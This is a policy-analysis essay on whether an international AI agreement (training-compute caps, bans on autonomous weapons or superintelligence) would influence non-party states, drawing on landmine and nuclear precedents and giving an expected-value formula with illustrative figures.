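Snyder thinks shaming is less likely to backfire when it concerns a particular act the target can change, when it comes from inside the group, and when it doesn't condemn popular customs. He cites Chinese nationalists who turned people against foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward. Foreign critics could not have made that appeal to national pride as convincingly.

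Snyder's argument relies mainly on psychological research about individuals and groups. It may also apply less to weapons than to human rights. He found that the abuses in all ten Human Rights Watch reports he examined reflected widespread public attitudes, such as prejudice against a minority. Few people see tear gas or sarin as part of their national identity, so condemning those weapons should provoke less popular anger. Condemning nuclear programmes is more likely to provoke a backlash, because governments often present them as national achievements.

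In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that shaming often provokes resistance and can worsen the abuses it condemns, and that its effect depends most on the relationship between critic and target. According to a review of the book in Inside Story, people have a reason to dismiss a rival's criticism because the rival is hostile. A friend's criticism is harder to dismiss, and the friend can also withdraw benefits such as trade, aid or military support.

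The clearest evidence for this comes from *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018), a study of 41,066 recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations but only 56% of those that demanded a change in behaviour. Military allies and other strategic partners made milder demands on average. Governments accepted severe demands from these partners more often than similar demands from states with weaker ties.

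But accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and Schmidt found that being under review didn't measurably reduce torture or political killings that year. Terman and Voeten grouped demands into only three levels of severity, so friends may have chosen easier requests within the same level. Terman notes in a later study that rivals tend to raise the subjects that most threaten a government's standing, so they might get more refusals partly because of what they ask for.

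Other evidence suggests backlash is not the usual result. Schmidt found no sign that reviews worsened governments' conduct, and the lottery makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of countries that critics chose to condemn. But the reviews are fairly polite and every country faces them, so they don't show how a government reacts when a rival singles it out. An article in openDemocracy reports that public criticism by human rights organisations improved governments' conduct under the right conditions.

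A state's friends can choose not to put pressure on it. Russia helped bring its ally Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the alternative was an American attack. But in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Russia's own use of tear gas shows the opposite problem, where states are willing to apply pressure but have less left to withdraw. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand all signed the November 2026 appeal, but they had already imposed sanctions on Russia over the invasion.

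## Whether an AI agreement would have similar effects

No AI treaty offers a direct test yet. The only binding one, a Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), governments that sign it take on no duties specific to general-purpose AI, the versatile models behind chatbots. Predictions about a stricter treaty therefore depend on how closely it would resemble earlier bans, and on what governments and companies have done without such a treaty.

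The answer also depends on what the agreement would prohibit. Three proposals are different enough to need separate treatment:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These weapons use sensor data to choose human targets and attack them without a person approving each attack.
- A limit on training runs. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.
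- A ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

### Six features that help a ban reach outsiders

Several features of landmines helped the ban influence states outside it. Their victims were visible, and the line between having a mine and not having one was simple. Many armies could do without mines, or thought they had substitutes. Outsiders could often observe whether a government used mines. The ban also built on the duty to spare civilians, which its opponents already accepted.

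Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth propose a similar list in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that arms control depends partly on whether a weapon's military value outweighs the horror it causes, and partly on practical matters such as clear rules and verification. They think a ban on all military AI is infeasible but narrower bans might work. Their criteria are about whether arms control succeeds at all, but influencing a state that has refused to join is harder.

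| Feature | Autonomous weapons that target people | Training runs above a limit | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes, but hard to tell from victims of piloted drones | None from training itself | None unless the ban fails |
| Simple line | Disputed | A number, which would need lowering over time | No agreed definition |
| Low military cost | No, especially where radio jamming is common | Depends on the limit | No, if it would give a decisive advantage |
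| Substitutes | Piloted drones; weapons that attack only equipment | Smaller or older models | Specialised AI, for some purposes |
| Observable conduct | The attack, but rarely the software | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Very little |
| Older norm | The duty to spare civilians | None against training | Recent public warnings |

The autonomous weapons ban most resembles the landmine ban, but states outside it could evade it more easily. A mine stays in the ground as evidence, whereas a drone that chose its own target may look the same as one a soldier steered. An accused government could say a person approved the attack, and investigators would need the drone's software or records to disprove it.

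Giving up such weapons could also put an army at a disadvantage. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself still works. Armies can instead use drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect. If cables or better radios work nearly as well, states outside a ban would lose less by following it.

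Visible victims help but are not essential. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them on a large scale. But the ban was narrow and let armies keep lasers for other purposes, such as aiming weapons.

The legislature of a country outside the treaty could copy a numerical limit on AI training into a bill much more easily than it could define adequate human control of a weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same number.

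But a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do the 10^24 FLOP run in two years and the 10^22 FLOP run in about a week. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, and a state outside the treaty that had accepted one limit might not accept a lower one.

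A large training run also injures nobody, so campaigners would have to condemn it for what it might lead to. They would find little support in existing law. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models whose developers have extra safety duties, but it doesn't treat training such models as wrong.

The two drafts would both ban superintelligence, but they define it differently. Scher and colleagues define it as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, which could include systems that pose no such threat. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above their agreement's limits is aimed at superintelligence. In practice, their ban would then depend on the training limit and share its weakness.

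A norm against superintelligence is beginning to form. Scher and colleagues note that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But they signed as individuals, and no major AI power has accepted such a rule. Researchers could also make much of the progress towards superintelligence on computers that nobody outside their company can inspect.

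### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention that also produced the older restrictions on landmines. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Support for action has been much wider in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. *Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reports that 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 and 166 for its second a year later. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

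Most supporters want a treaty with two prohibitions, which Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) describes as a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and a ban on weapons that target people. The second ban is simpler to define, because people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" control. But it is also open to dispute, since a weapon designed to attack vehicles also kills the people inside them.

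The convention's members met again in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

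According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, even though Ukraine depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia. But this position did not commit Ukraine to anything, because Russia was likely to block the protocol, and Ukraine has already broken the mine ban during the same war.

The talks show that a norm can attract most of the world's governments before there is a treaty, but not that it restrains anyone. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that according to activists, armies have in a few cases used drones that can strike independently, but not yet widely. Their use may be limited simply because the technology is new. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since November 2012, more than a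 year before the Geneva talks began, so the talks can't have caused that policy.

A government's votes are also a poor guide to its conduct. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the same principle in 2024. No government wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each had its own reason for this restraint.

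Supporters could still copy the landmine campaign. When this convention's consensus rule blocked a total ban on mines in 1996, willing governments negotiated one elsewhere. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do the same for autonomous weapons. The largest military powers would probably stay outside such a treaty, as they did with the mine ban, so much of its value would depend on indirect effects.

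### Why influence might carry over to AI

The best reason to expect an AI treaty to affect outsiders is that only a few companies supply AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory the chips use. A state that lost access to these suppliers could not replace them quickly, whereas an armed group can make a landmine from common materials.

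Withholding supplies would put the least pressure on the United States and China, the two countries whose restraint would matter most. If both joined, a smaller country that stayed out would find it very hard to get enough chips to compete. If China stayed out, the treaty would add less, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and manufacturing equipment, and China is developing its own suppliers. If the United States stayed out, members would have to withhold parts from the country where Nvidia is based and on which many of them depend for their defence.

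The small number of skilled developers could also help. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If even a few dozen of these people refused to work on a prohibited project, a company would notice. An arms manufacturer can more easily replace a worker who objects to assembling mines.

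In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Staff can therefore bring a norm into a company even when no treaty requires it. But the effect can be weak. Other contractors continued the Pentagon's project, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

Investors and customers could apply similar pressure. A company in a state outside the agreement may want to sell to governments and businesses in member states, which could refuse to buy from it if it exceeded the training limit. Refusing to buy would work better against a company that earns much of its revenue abroad than against a military laboratory. It would also depend on members having acceptable alternatives, since they would be giving up a useful product to punish its maker.

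### Why it might not

The companies that stopped making cluster munitions gave up a small business with few buyers. Advanced AI is the main business of several developers, and governments see it as a source of economic growth, military power and national prestige. Foreign condemnation could therefore provoke backlash, as it has with nuclear programmes. A government could tell its public that rivals want to stop it from catching up, and this would be partly true if the limit were set near the level the leading countries had already reached.

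An outsider might also gain more from developing AI when others hold back. A country's landmines become hardly more useful when a neighbour gives up its own. But a country that keeps training larger models while its rivals observe a limit could gain a lead that they can't easily close. In that case, the treaty could make staying outside more attractive and prompt a non-party to invest more.

An agreement could instead slow a non-party that is rushing mainly because it fears losing. If a verified limit held back its rivals, the non-party could move more slowly and spend longer on safety. This is more likely if its leaders believe that powerful AI might escape their control than if they see it as an ordinary economic prize. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the non-party's view of the danger, which a treaty may not change.

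One determined outsider could also undo an AI treaty's direct effect by giving members a strong reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines NATO countries and China accepting a training limit while a country that was far behind acquires enough chips to match them. He recommends a notice period of only four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could withdraw before losing their lead.

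Concealment is the other serious problem. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Inspectors who know where a data centre is still can't tell from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

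Improvements to software are harder still to detect. A few researchers with ordinary computers can look for a more efficient training method and easily share what they find. Finished models are also easy to share. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are freely available to download, and no treaty could recall every copy. Miotti's draft would nevertheless ban possessing and using models above that threshold, while Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep them but forbid extensive further training.

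### Is AI more like nuclear weapons than landmines?

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) draws three lessons from nuclear history. The first two are that building norms into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that complex military AI will remain prone to accidents, so a promise of meaningful human control may not make it safe.

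The lesson about institutions supports a treaty, but we can't tell from the nuclear record how much the norm contributed to restraint. Most of the restraint also came from members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, while India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside it. The comparison suggests that an AI treaty would work mainly through membership and inspections, with only a small effect on determined outsiders.

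Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, reject the nuclear model in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). There are good grounds for their doubt. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't fall threefold each year, as the computing power needed for a given AI capability does. Private companies lead AI development and sell the results to millions of customers, whereas governments have always controlled nuclear weapons. The world also saw in 1945 what a nuclear bomb does, while the worst harms predicted from AI have not happened.

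How well the comparison with past treaties holds depends on what an AI agreement prohibits. A training limit resembles nuclear controls, because both restrict a scarce physical input that few countries can produce. A ban on autonomous weapons is more like the mine ban, since many countries could make the weapons and the main objection is harm to people in war. A ban on superintelligence is in some ways closer to the ban on biological weapons than to either of these, because in both cases researchers can hide dangerous work inside civilian laboratories and an accident could cause harm far beyond the country responsible. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because a ban without inspectors led the state to hide the programme but not to keep it small.

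The claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons is about half right for a training limit but misleading as a general rule. Even where it holds, it is a stronger argument for controlling supply than for relying on stigma.

### How draft treaties deal with outsiders

Published drafts differ greatly in how they treat non-parties.

| Proposal | Stigma | Denial of chips | Force against non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
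| Miotti, 2023 | No specific provision | None | None |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2025 | Not the main tool | Yes, until the state complies | Not part of the chip agreement |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Minor | Yes, with broad controls | Yes, as a last resort |
| Finke, 2026 | Reputation is the main reason for members to comply | Not assumed to be reliable | Not assumed |

Miotti's draft has no clause on non-parties. It would enter into force after only two states ratified it, so every major developer could still be outside it at that point. Members would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto a response. The treaty could influence non-parties only through stigma or through pressure that members chose to apply themselves.

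*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. They could reconsider once a state complied. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which exempted outsiders that followed the rules, this would reward compliance and not just signing.

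The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It begins with the United States and China as governing members, and only parties could own large clusters of AI chips, under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to anyone else. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders other processors made with technology at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011. Such processors are common in consumer electronics, so the restriction would hurt a non-party even if it had no interest in advanced AI.

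Under the draft, the one lawful way for outsiders to get computing power would be to rent chips in member states over the internet. The treaty's monitoring would cover those chips, so a company from a non-party would have to respect the training limit while using them. That would be a clear indirect effect, though the draft suggests that members could remove this access if necessary.

If these measures failed, members could use sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. The draft applies these powers to members and non-members alike. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period, and could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

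Members can agree among themselves not to treat such an attack as aggression, but their agreement can't take away an outsider's legal rights. Scher and colleagues justify early strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments and lawyers would dispute this if the danger were still years away. Military threats would also be least credible against a nuclear-armed state, and might lead a weaker state to scatter its chips among sites that are harder to find.

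The draft hardly relies on stigma. The authors say that making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable would probably have a large effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But they offer this as advice for controlling research inside a country, and they don't expect disapproval to stop a foreign government.

They do describe one way for an outsider to follow the rules without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Nonproliferation Treaty, they note, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest something similar for AI, which would matter a lot because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan's dependence on American protection would explain much of its cooperation, so Taiwan is a poor model for a state that doesn't need that protection.

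If a state joins an AI agreement to regain access to chips, its later restraint counts as wider membership rather than an effect on outsiders, as with the Montreal Protocol. Sanctions or attacks that members would have carried out anyway aren't an effect of the treaty, though the treaty may help members coordinate them.

### Pledges and talks without a treaty

Some governments have already adopted non-binding AI standards written by organisations they do not belong to. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had 47 adherents in 2024. Nine of them, including Brazil and Argentina, were not OECD members. But following these principles involves little that a government would find painful, so adopting them is weak evidence of whether it would give up a powerful model.

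The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from employees of AI companies. It is evidence that some people who could influence developers are willing to take a public stand, as Maas's lesson about expert communities suggests they might be. Such employees might use a treaty to argue for restraint even if their own government had not joined. It isn't evidence that their employers would listen, or that the people who signed are typical. It would be much better evidence if employees refused to work on particular projects and their companies then changed what they train.

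On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these measures limits the size of a training run.

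The accord shows that competing companies will publicly endorse a common standard when their government asks them to, but not that they would keep to it even if doing so seriously harmed their interests. If companies that didn't sign also appointed auditors, the accord could become a small test of whether such agreements influence outsiders. Even then, an analyst would have to rule out other causes, such as demands from insurers or the expectation of new laws.

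The United States and China agreed to their own talks a few days earlier. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel can reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. It does not limit either country's AI, so any restraint that followed would need another explanation.

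The dialogue is more relevant to whether the two countries would join a treaty than to how a treaty would affect countries outside it, but the two questions are connected. If both joined, they could put pressure on the countries that stayed out by denying chips to almost any of them. If either refused, the treaty would have to influence a country with its own leading developers, a nuclear arsenal and a good reason to keep developing AI.

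## Adding indirect effects to an expected-value estimate

An expected value is the average of a decision's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The usual estimate for a treaty multiplies adoption, compliance and effectiveness, and leaves out indirect effects. These are easy to add to the arithmetic but much harder to estimate without double-counting what the other factors already include.

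### The argument for counting them

The case for including indirect effects has four premises:

1. An expected value should count every consequence of a decision.
2. A treaty's influence on non-parties and non-compliant states is one of its consequences.
3. The chance of adoption, the compliance rate and the effectiveness of compliance don't already include that influence.
4. An analyst can put limits on its size.

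If all four are true, leaving the influence out is a mistake even when nobody can measure it well, because leaving it out has the same result as estimating it at zero.

Almost by definition, an expected value should count every consequence. In practice every estimate omits some effects, which does no harm if they are small or the same for all the options. Someone choosing between two drafts of one treaty can ignore an effect that both drafts would have. The principle applies to downsides as well as benefits. Scher and colleagues list several downsides of the agreement they propose, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, some added risk of authoritarian rule, and losses for industry and financial markets. They still judge the agreement worthwhile, but they don't support that judgment with a calculation. An analyst who counts a treaty's good influence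 on outsiders but ignores downsides like these biases the estimate in the treaty's favor.

Influence on outsiders counts toward the treaty's expected value only if the treaty caused it, so the effects of existing American limits on chip sales to China, for example, don't count.

Whether the other factors already include the influence depends on where their numbers came from. Often they do include some of it.

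A treaty can't remove more risk than outsiders pose, so an analyst can cap the benefit of its effect on them, but there is no comparable cap on the harm. If non-parties account for four percentage points of risk, a treaty can lower the total by at most four points through its effect on them, but it could in principle raise the total by much more. Only evidence about how outsiders behave can show that the worst cases are implausible.

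### A formula that separates the effects

The following formula keeps the direct and indirect effects apart:

reduction in risk = R × {a × [s·c·e + s·(1 − c)·v + (1 − s)·n] + (1 − a)·f}

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Risk of a catastrophe without a treaty | 10% |
| a | Chance that states adopt the treaty | 0.2 |
| s | Share of the risk that comes from parties | 0.6 |
| c | Part of the parties' share that comes from those that comply | 0.7 |
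| e | Proportional reduction in risk among compliers | 0.5 |
| v | Proportional reduction among violators | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| n | Proportional reduction among non-parties | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| f | Proportional reduction among everyone if the treaty fails | 0 or 0.02 |

Every reduction is measured against what the group would have done if nobody had tried to negotiate a treaty. The values of v, n and f can be negative, in which case the risk rises.

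The direct effect is s·c·e, or 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the treaty would remove 21% of the risk if states adopted it. The chance that they adopt it is 20%, so the expected reduction is 4.2% of the original 10% risk, or 0.42 percentage points.

If the treaty also makes violators and non-parties 10% less dangerous, the total rises by 0.116 points to 0.536, since violators account for 18% of the risk (0.6 × 0.3) and non-parties for 40%. If the treaty makes both groups 10% more dangerous instead, the total falls to 0.304.

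Even if the treaty fails, governments might have learned something about the danger from the negotiators, and so everyone might behave slightly better. If that makes everyone 2% less dangerous, it adds 0.16 points. This is more than the gain from a 10% improvement among violators and non-parties, because failure is four times as likely as success and f applies to the whole risk.

| v and n | f | Expected reduction, in percentage points |
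|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.420 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.536 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.304 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.696 |
| −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.144 |

With these inputs, changing f moves the result about seven times as much as changing both v and n by the same amount. A failed attempt would cancel the direct benefit if it made everyone just over 5% more dangerous, as would values of about −0.36 for both v and n.

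There is little evidence about f, and it points in both directions. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force. It may have helped end testing, but it may also have encouraged India to test. Warnings about a technology can also attract people to it. OpenAI's founders gave the dangers of AI as one of their reasons for starting a company to build it.

Whether f belongs in the estimate depends on the decision. A donor deciding whether to fund a campaign for a treaty should include f, since the campaign may well fail, but a government deciding whether to join a treaty already in force should leave it out.

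In the example, parties account for most of the risk, so the direct effect is large. A treaty among middle-sized countries would be easier to adopt but would cover much less. If its chance of adoption is 0.6 and its parties account for only 10% of the risk, the direct effect is 0.21 points, with the same values of c and e. The treaty gains another 0.27 points if non-parties become 5% less dangerous, but does slightly more harm than good if they become 5% more dangerous. For an AI treaty without the United States or China, the effect on non-parties could therefore decide whether the treaty is worth having.

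### Counting the same benefit twice

Besides affecting outsiders, norms make governments more willing to adopt a treaty and to comply with it. Suppose a norm against very large training runs raises the chance of adoption, a, from 0.15 to 0.2. In the worked example, this increases the direct effect from 0.315 to 0.42 points. An analyst who has set a at 0.2 has already counted this extra 0.105, so adding another 0.105 for "the effect of norms" would count it twice.

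States that join under pressure cause a similar problem. If members refuse to sell chips to a state that accounts for 10% of the risk, and it joins to regain access, then s rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the direct effect rises to 0.49 points. Now n should describe only the remaining 30% of the risk, so the analyst shouldn't also raise it to reflect this state's better behavior.

The value of e can also include effects on outsiders by accident. For example, an analyst might estimate how well weapons bans work from the worldwide fall in mine exports after the 1990s, which includes exporters that never joined the ban. Adding n would then count their restraint twice. Similarly, c can overlap with v if it comes from a scale that gives partial credit to states that break the rules only slightly.

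To avoid counting the same restraint more than once, the analyst can first fix the list of parties, then put every state in exactly one group for each scenario and ask how each group's conduct differs from what it would have been without the treaty. This won't separate the treaty's effect from that of the campaign or an older norm.

### When the direction is uncertain

An estimate should include v and n even if nobody knows whether they are positive or negative. Leaving them out makes the estimate look more certain than it is, and it gives the wrong average unless the plausible gains and losses balance. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a treaty makes non-parties 10% less dangerous and a 30% chance that it makes them 30% more dangerous. The treaty will probably make non-parties less dangerous, but the average value of n is −0.02.

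For AI, there are specific reasons to expect effects in each direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because much of China's progress builds on American work. This would make n positive even without any norm or stigma. But any American slowdown would have this effect, including one that Congress imposed without a treaty.

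In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how restraint can instead raise the total risk. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At full speed, the leader's development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and including the racing follower brings the global chance to 80%. Gan then adds a rule that slows the leader's development whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own development to 65% but raises the global chance to 97%.

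This happens because the rule slows the leader late, when its systems are already very capable and every month is dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level. An analyst who looked only at the country bound by the rule would report a 10-point improvement, even though the world's risk had risen by 17 points.

The result depends on the kind of restraint. In the same model, a 12-month pause that the leader uses for safety research lowers the global risk to 29%. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and takes several of them from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The follower's path is also fixed, so the leader's actions can't slow it down or speed it up. The model therefore shows that the risk from an unrestrained outsider can outweigh the benefit of a member's restraint, but not how a treaty would change the outsider's decisions.

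Violators are just as hard to predict. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would win under its proposed agreement at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so a government could gain by joining and cheating even if its secret project never succeeded. Such a government would have fewer chips than in an open race, which could make v positive, but it would also lack outside safety checks, which could make v negative.

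### A number that advocates can choose

An advocate can make a treaty look better by raising v and n. Setting both to 0.5 raises the estimated risk reduction in the worked example by 0.58 points, to one percentage point. An opponent can set both to −0.5, and the same treaty then appears to increase the risk by 0.16 points. Either pair of values could be right, and nobody could observe the true values even after the treaty had been in force for years.

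The chance of adoption also depends on judgment, but forecasters can eventually check their estimates of it against events, which they can't do for n. This justifies stricter rules for v, n and f than for the other inputs. An analyst should choose ranges for these three before calculating the result, publish the reasons for each range, and allow negative values unless there is good evidence against them.

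If the estimate for a treaty includes its influence on states outside it, the estimates for competing policies, such as domestic regulation, should include their influence on foreign governments too. Otherwise the treaty may seem more valuable only because its estimate includes more of its benefits.

Leaving out the indirect effects would remove this opportunity for bias, but it would also treat them as zero for every treaty, even one whose members planned to cut outsiders off from a product they can't replace.

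### What published estimates count

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), has estimated its own chance of success. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of a ban at about 10% if the group has $50 million a year and about 30% if it has $500 million. They say they reached these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", but they list six barriers they considered. For instance, the group would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very quickly, and make the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.

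They don't publish a probability for each barrier, and the overall chance is very sensitive to those probabilities. If all six barriers were equally hard, the group would need about a 68% chance of passing each one, given that it had passed the earlier ones, to have a 10% chance overall. At 50% each, the overall chance would be below 2%.

Their definition of success covers a ban that the major powers join, and also one that China or others reject, if the coalition behind it can deter those states from developing superintelligence. The 10% therefore already includes the benefit of deterring non-parties. An analyst who used it as *a* and then added a positive *n* for the deterred states would count that benefit twice. Miotti and his co-authors do not estimate what a failed campaign would achieve or damage, although their own figures imply that failure is more likely than success at either budget.

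Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a different approach for Plan A, their proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That 15% covers catastrophe from any source, so it already accounts for what violators and non-parties would do. If the risk without Plan A were 50%, an invented figure, the plan's expected benefit would be a 35-point reduction in risk multiplied by its 5 to 20% chance of happening, or 1.75 to 7 percentage points.

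Estimating the overall risk under a treaty in one step avoids double counting, but readers can't see how much of the benefit comes from the treaty's effect on outsiders. A one-step estimate also brings back the selection effect. The United States and China may agree to something like Plan A only if their leaders are already unusually worried about AI, and such leaders might have been careful without an agreement. Part of the difference in risk between a world with the plan and one without it would then come from the leaders' caution.

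Other published models estimate whether states would keep an agreement. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time. A country that is caught in time gets 1.0, so a 32% chance of this makes cheating no better than complying. But the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the time the leader has to respond to cheating shrinks from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, and the agreement needs increasingly intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, that monitoring costs more than the countries would gain from cooperating after about month 19. An estimate that uses a single compliance rate for the whole agreement would miss these changes.

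*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar calculation for agreements enforced partly by devices built into AI chips. In one of its cases, defecting would be rational only if it gave a country at least three-to-one odds of winning the AI race. The analysis is very sensitive to how much a country expects to gain from winning. Finke suggests assigning values to states' aims in a similar way to set the conditions for ending an agreement. All three works help more with c and the conditions for joining than with a state that never joins.

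In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which corresponds to valuing a life at $10 million. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no value. If R in the worked example were the chance that everyone dies, the direct effect of 0.42 points would be worth $42,000 per person, and the 0.116 points from violators and non-parties would be worth $11,600. Even a small indirect effect, if real, would therefore be valuable, and a negative effect of the same size would lower the estimate by the same amount.

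### Choosing ranges for the inputs

R should be the risk of catastrophe if there is no treaty. Surveys usually ask for the overall risk, which already allows for some international cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the risk without coordination is presumably higher. The correction is small when the treaty's expected effect is small. If a survey's 10% already included the direct effect in the worked example, R would be about 10.4%.

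Forecasting sites can help estimate the chance that a treaty is adopted. A July 2025 copy of Metaculus' question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) shows a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. An August 2025 copy, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, shows 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. These forecasts predate the two countries' September 2026 agreement to hold talks. They also cover any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so the chance of a strict limit on training must be lower. The deadline matters too, because a treaty can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

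No such market exists for n. An analyst can begin with earlier treaties whose effects they can estimate at least roughly, and weight each of these reference cases by how closely it resembles the proposed treaty. The table does this for a limit on AI training, with invented reductions and weights.

| Reference case | Reduction among non-parties | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines before 2022 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
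| Landmines since 2022 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cluster munitions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
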